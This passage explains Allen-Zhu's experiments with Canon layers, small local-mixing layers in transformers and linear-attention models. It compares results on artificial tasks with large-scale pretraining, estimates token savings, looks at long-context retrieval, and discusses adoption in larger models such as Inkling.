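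h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the vector at position t, and training sets the weights separately for each value in the vector. A Canon layer can so act as a previous-token head, much as the mixed keys did in Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models. Allen-Zhu inserts Canon layers at up to four places in each transformer layer, which increases the number of parameters by at most 0.15 per cent.

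He first tested designs on artificial tasks, such as storing facts or following chains of links, in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. On these tasks, Canon layers improved both transformers and linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory that they update at each token. The simplest of these linear models, gated linear attention (GLA), gained the most. With Canon layers, it beat another linear model, Mamba2, and matched Gated DeltaNet, a more elaborate one that corrects what is already in memory.

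Most of these differences disappeared when Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The gains from Canon layers were generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. Someone who considered the larger experiment more realistic would have concluded that the artificial tasks were misleading.

### The same designs with ten times the data

Allen-Zhu then trained 16 transformers and 48 linear models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. These are the same 64 models that he tested on two-hop questions. He trained each design at its best two or three learning rates, so that a new design could not score better merely because the old one was badly tuned.

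This time the differences were visible, and at every size the worst transformer with Canon layers had a higher average over 13 benchmarks than the best one without them. The gain in that average was 0.8 to 1.5 points. Without Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet scored higher than GLA at every size, by up to 1.1 points. With them, the two were within 0.3 points, as expected from the artificial tasks. The ranking of the two designs thus depended on another part of the architecture. Researchers who compared them only without Canon layers would have credited the more elaborate memory with a gain that simple local mixing could provide.

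Parameter count cannot explain the difference between the null result and the later gains, since Canon layers helped even at 1.3 billion parameters. The new runs used at least ten times as many tokens and a better text collection. Allen-Zhu says he cannot tell which change produced the gains.

He also measured what fraction of training tokens Canon layers save. If a model without them reaches its final MMLU score after T tokens and a model with them first reaches the same score after t tokens, the saving is 1 − t/T. The table gives the results for training runs of 1 trillion tokens.

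| Parameters | Saving for transformers | Saving for gated linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 25% | 62% |
| 3 billion | 32% | 40% |
| 8 billion | 28% | 24% |

For GLA, the saving shrank as the models grew, unlike the advantage in Davidson's invented example, which grew with scale. A developer who measured the saving only at 1.3 billion parameters and assumed it would stay the same at 8 billion would have arrived at more than twice the true figure. Size may not be the whole explanation, because the linear models also trained on shorter stretches of text as they grew, from 16,384 tokens at a time down to 4,096, and the larger models had fewer training tokens per parameter.

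The saving for transformers shows no such decline, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend. The estimate for the smallest model is also imprecise, ranging from 21 to 46 per cent when the target score moves by one point. If the true figure is near the top of that range, the saving did fall with size. The transformers with Canon layers also used a different setting for encoding token positions, so their gain is the combined effect of both changes.

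Benchmark averages did not show another difference that results on the artificial tasks had predicted. Allen-Zhu gave the models five people's birth years, mixed with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. At 8 billion parameters, both kinds of transformer answered more than 97 per cent of these questions correctly, while the best linear model answered 68.2 per cent correctly. Yet almost all the linear models matched or beat the plain transformers on the benchmark average, so a developer who relied on that average could choose a model that is much worse at using its prompt. The prediction that linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly remains untested in ordinary pretraining, because nearly all the models scored close to chance on two-hop questions.

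The artificial tasks could reveal these differences because they gave the models plenty of practice at each skill, whereas two designs trained on web text may both fail to learn a skill and so look equally good. An artificial run also uses between a hundredth and a thousandth of the compute of one of the large runs, so a researcher can repeat it more easily.

### Tests by other people

Allen-Zhu tested his own predictions and chose which ones to list and how to measure them, which could bias the results. The risk is smaller because the main predictions came from an earlier paper, he tuned the baselines carefully, and anyone can examine his code and results. He also reports cases that went against the pattern, such as Canon layers lowering Mamba2's MMLU score by 2 to 3 points at 1.3 billion parameters. An independent team could still choose different tasks or find a better-tuned baseline.

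Some much larger models have adopted similar layers. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token, on 45 trillion tokens. Raschka points out in *inkling architecture benchmark notes* that every layer has short convolutions, which do the same kind of local mixing. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* explains them much as Allen-Zhu does, saying they handle local information so that attention and the experts don't have to. Allen-Zhu also mentions a 535-billion-parameter model from the open-model project Marin. Both models place the convolutions somewhat differently than he does.

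Adoption suggests that other developers consider the layers worth including at this scale, but it does not measure how much they help. Inkling also differs from other models in its data, attention and post-training, so the convolutions' contribution cannot be isolated from its benchmark scores. Short convolutions are older than Canon layers, and Inkling's designers may have had other reasons to use them. An independent test would train the same large model with and without the layers, after tuning both versions.

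Such a test could also reveal problems that don't appear at 8 billion parameters. Marin reused the data mix and training schedule of its 8-billion-parameter model for one with 32 billion, and they mostly worked. But the loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, and the team had to change the recipe partway through training.
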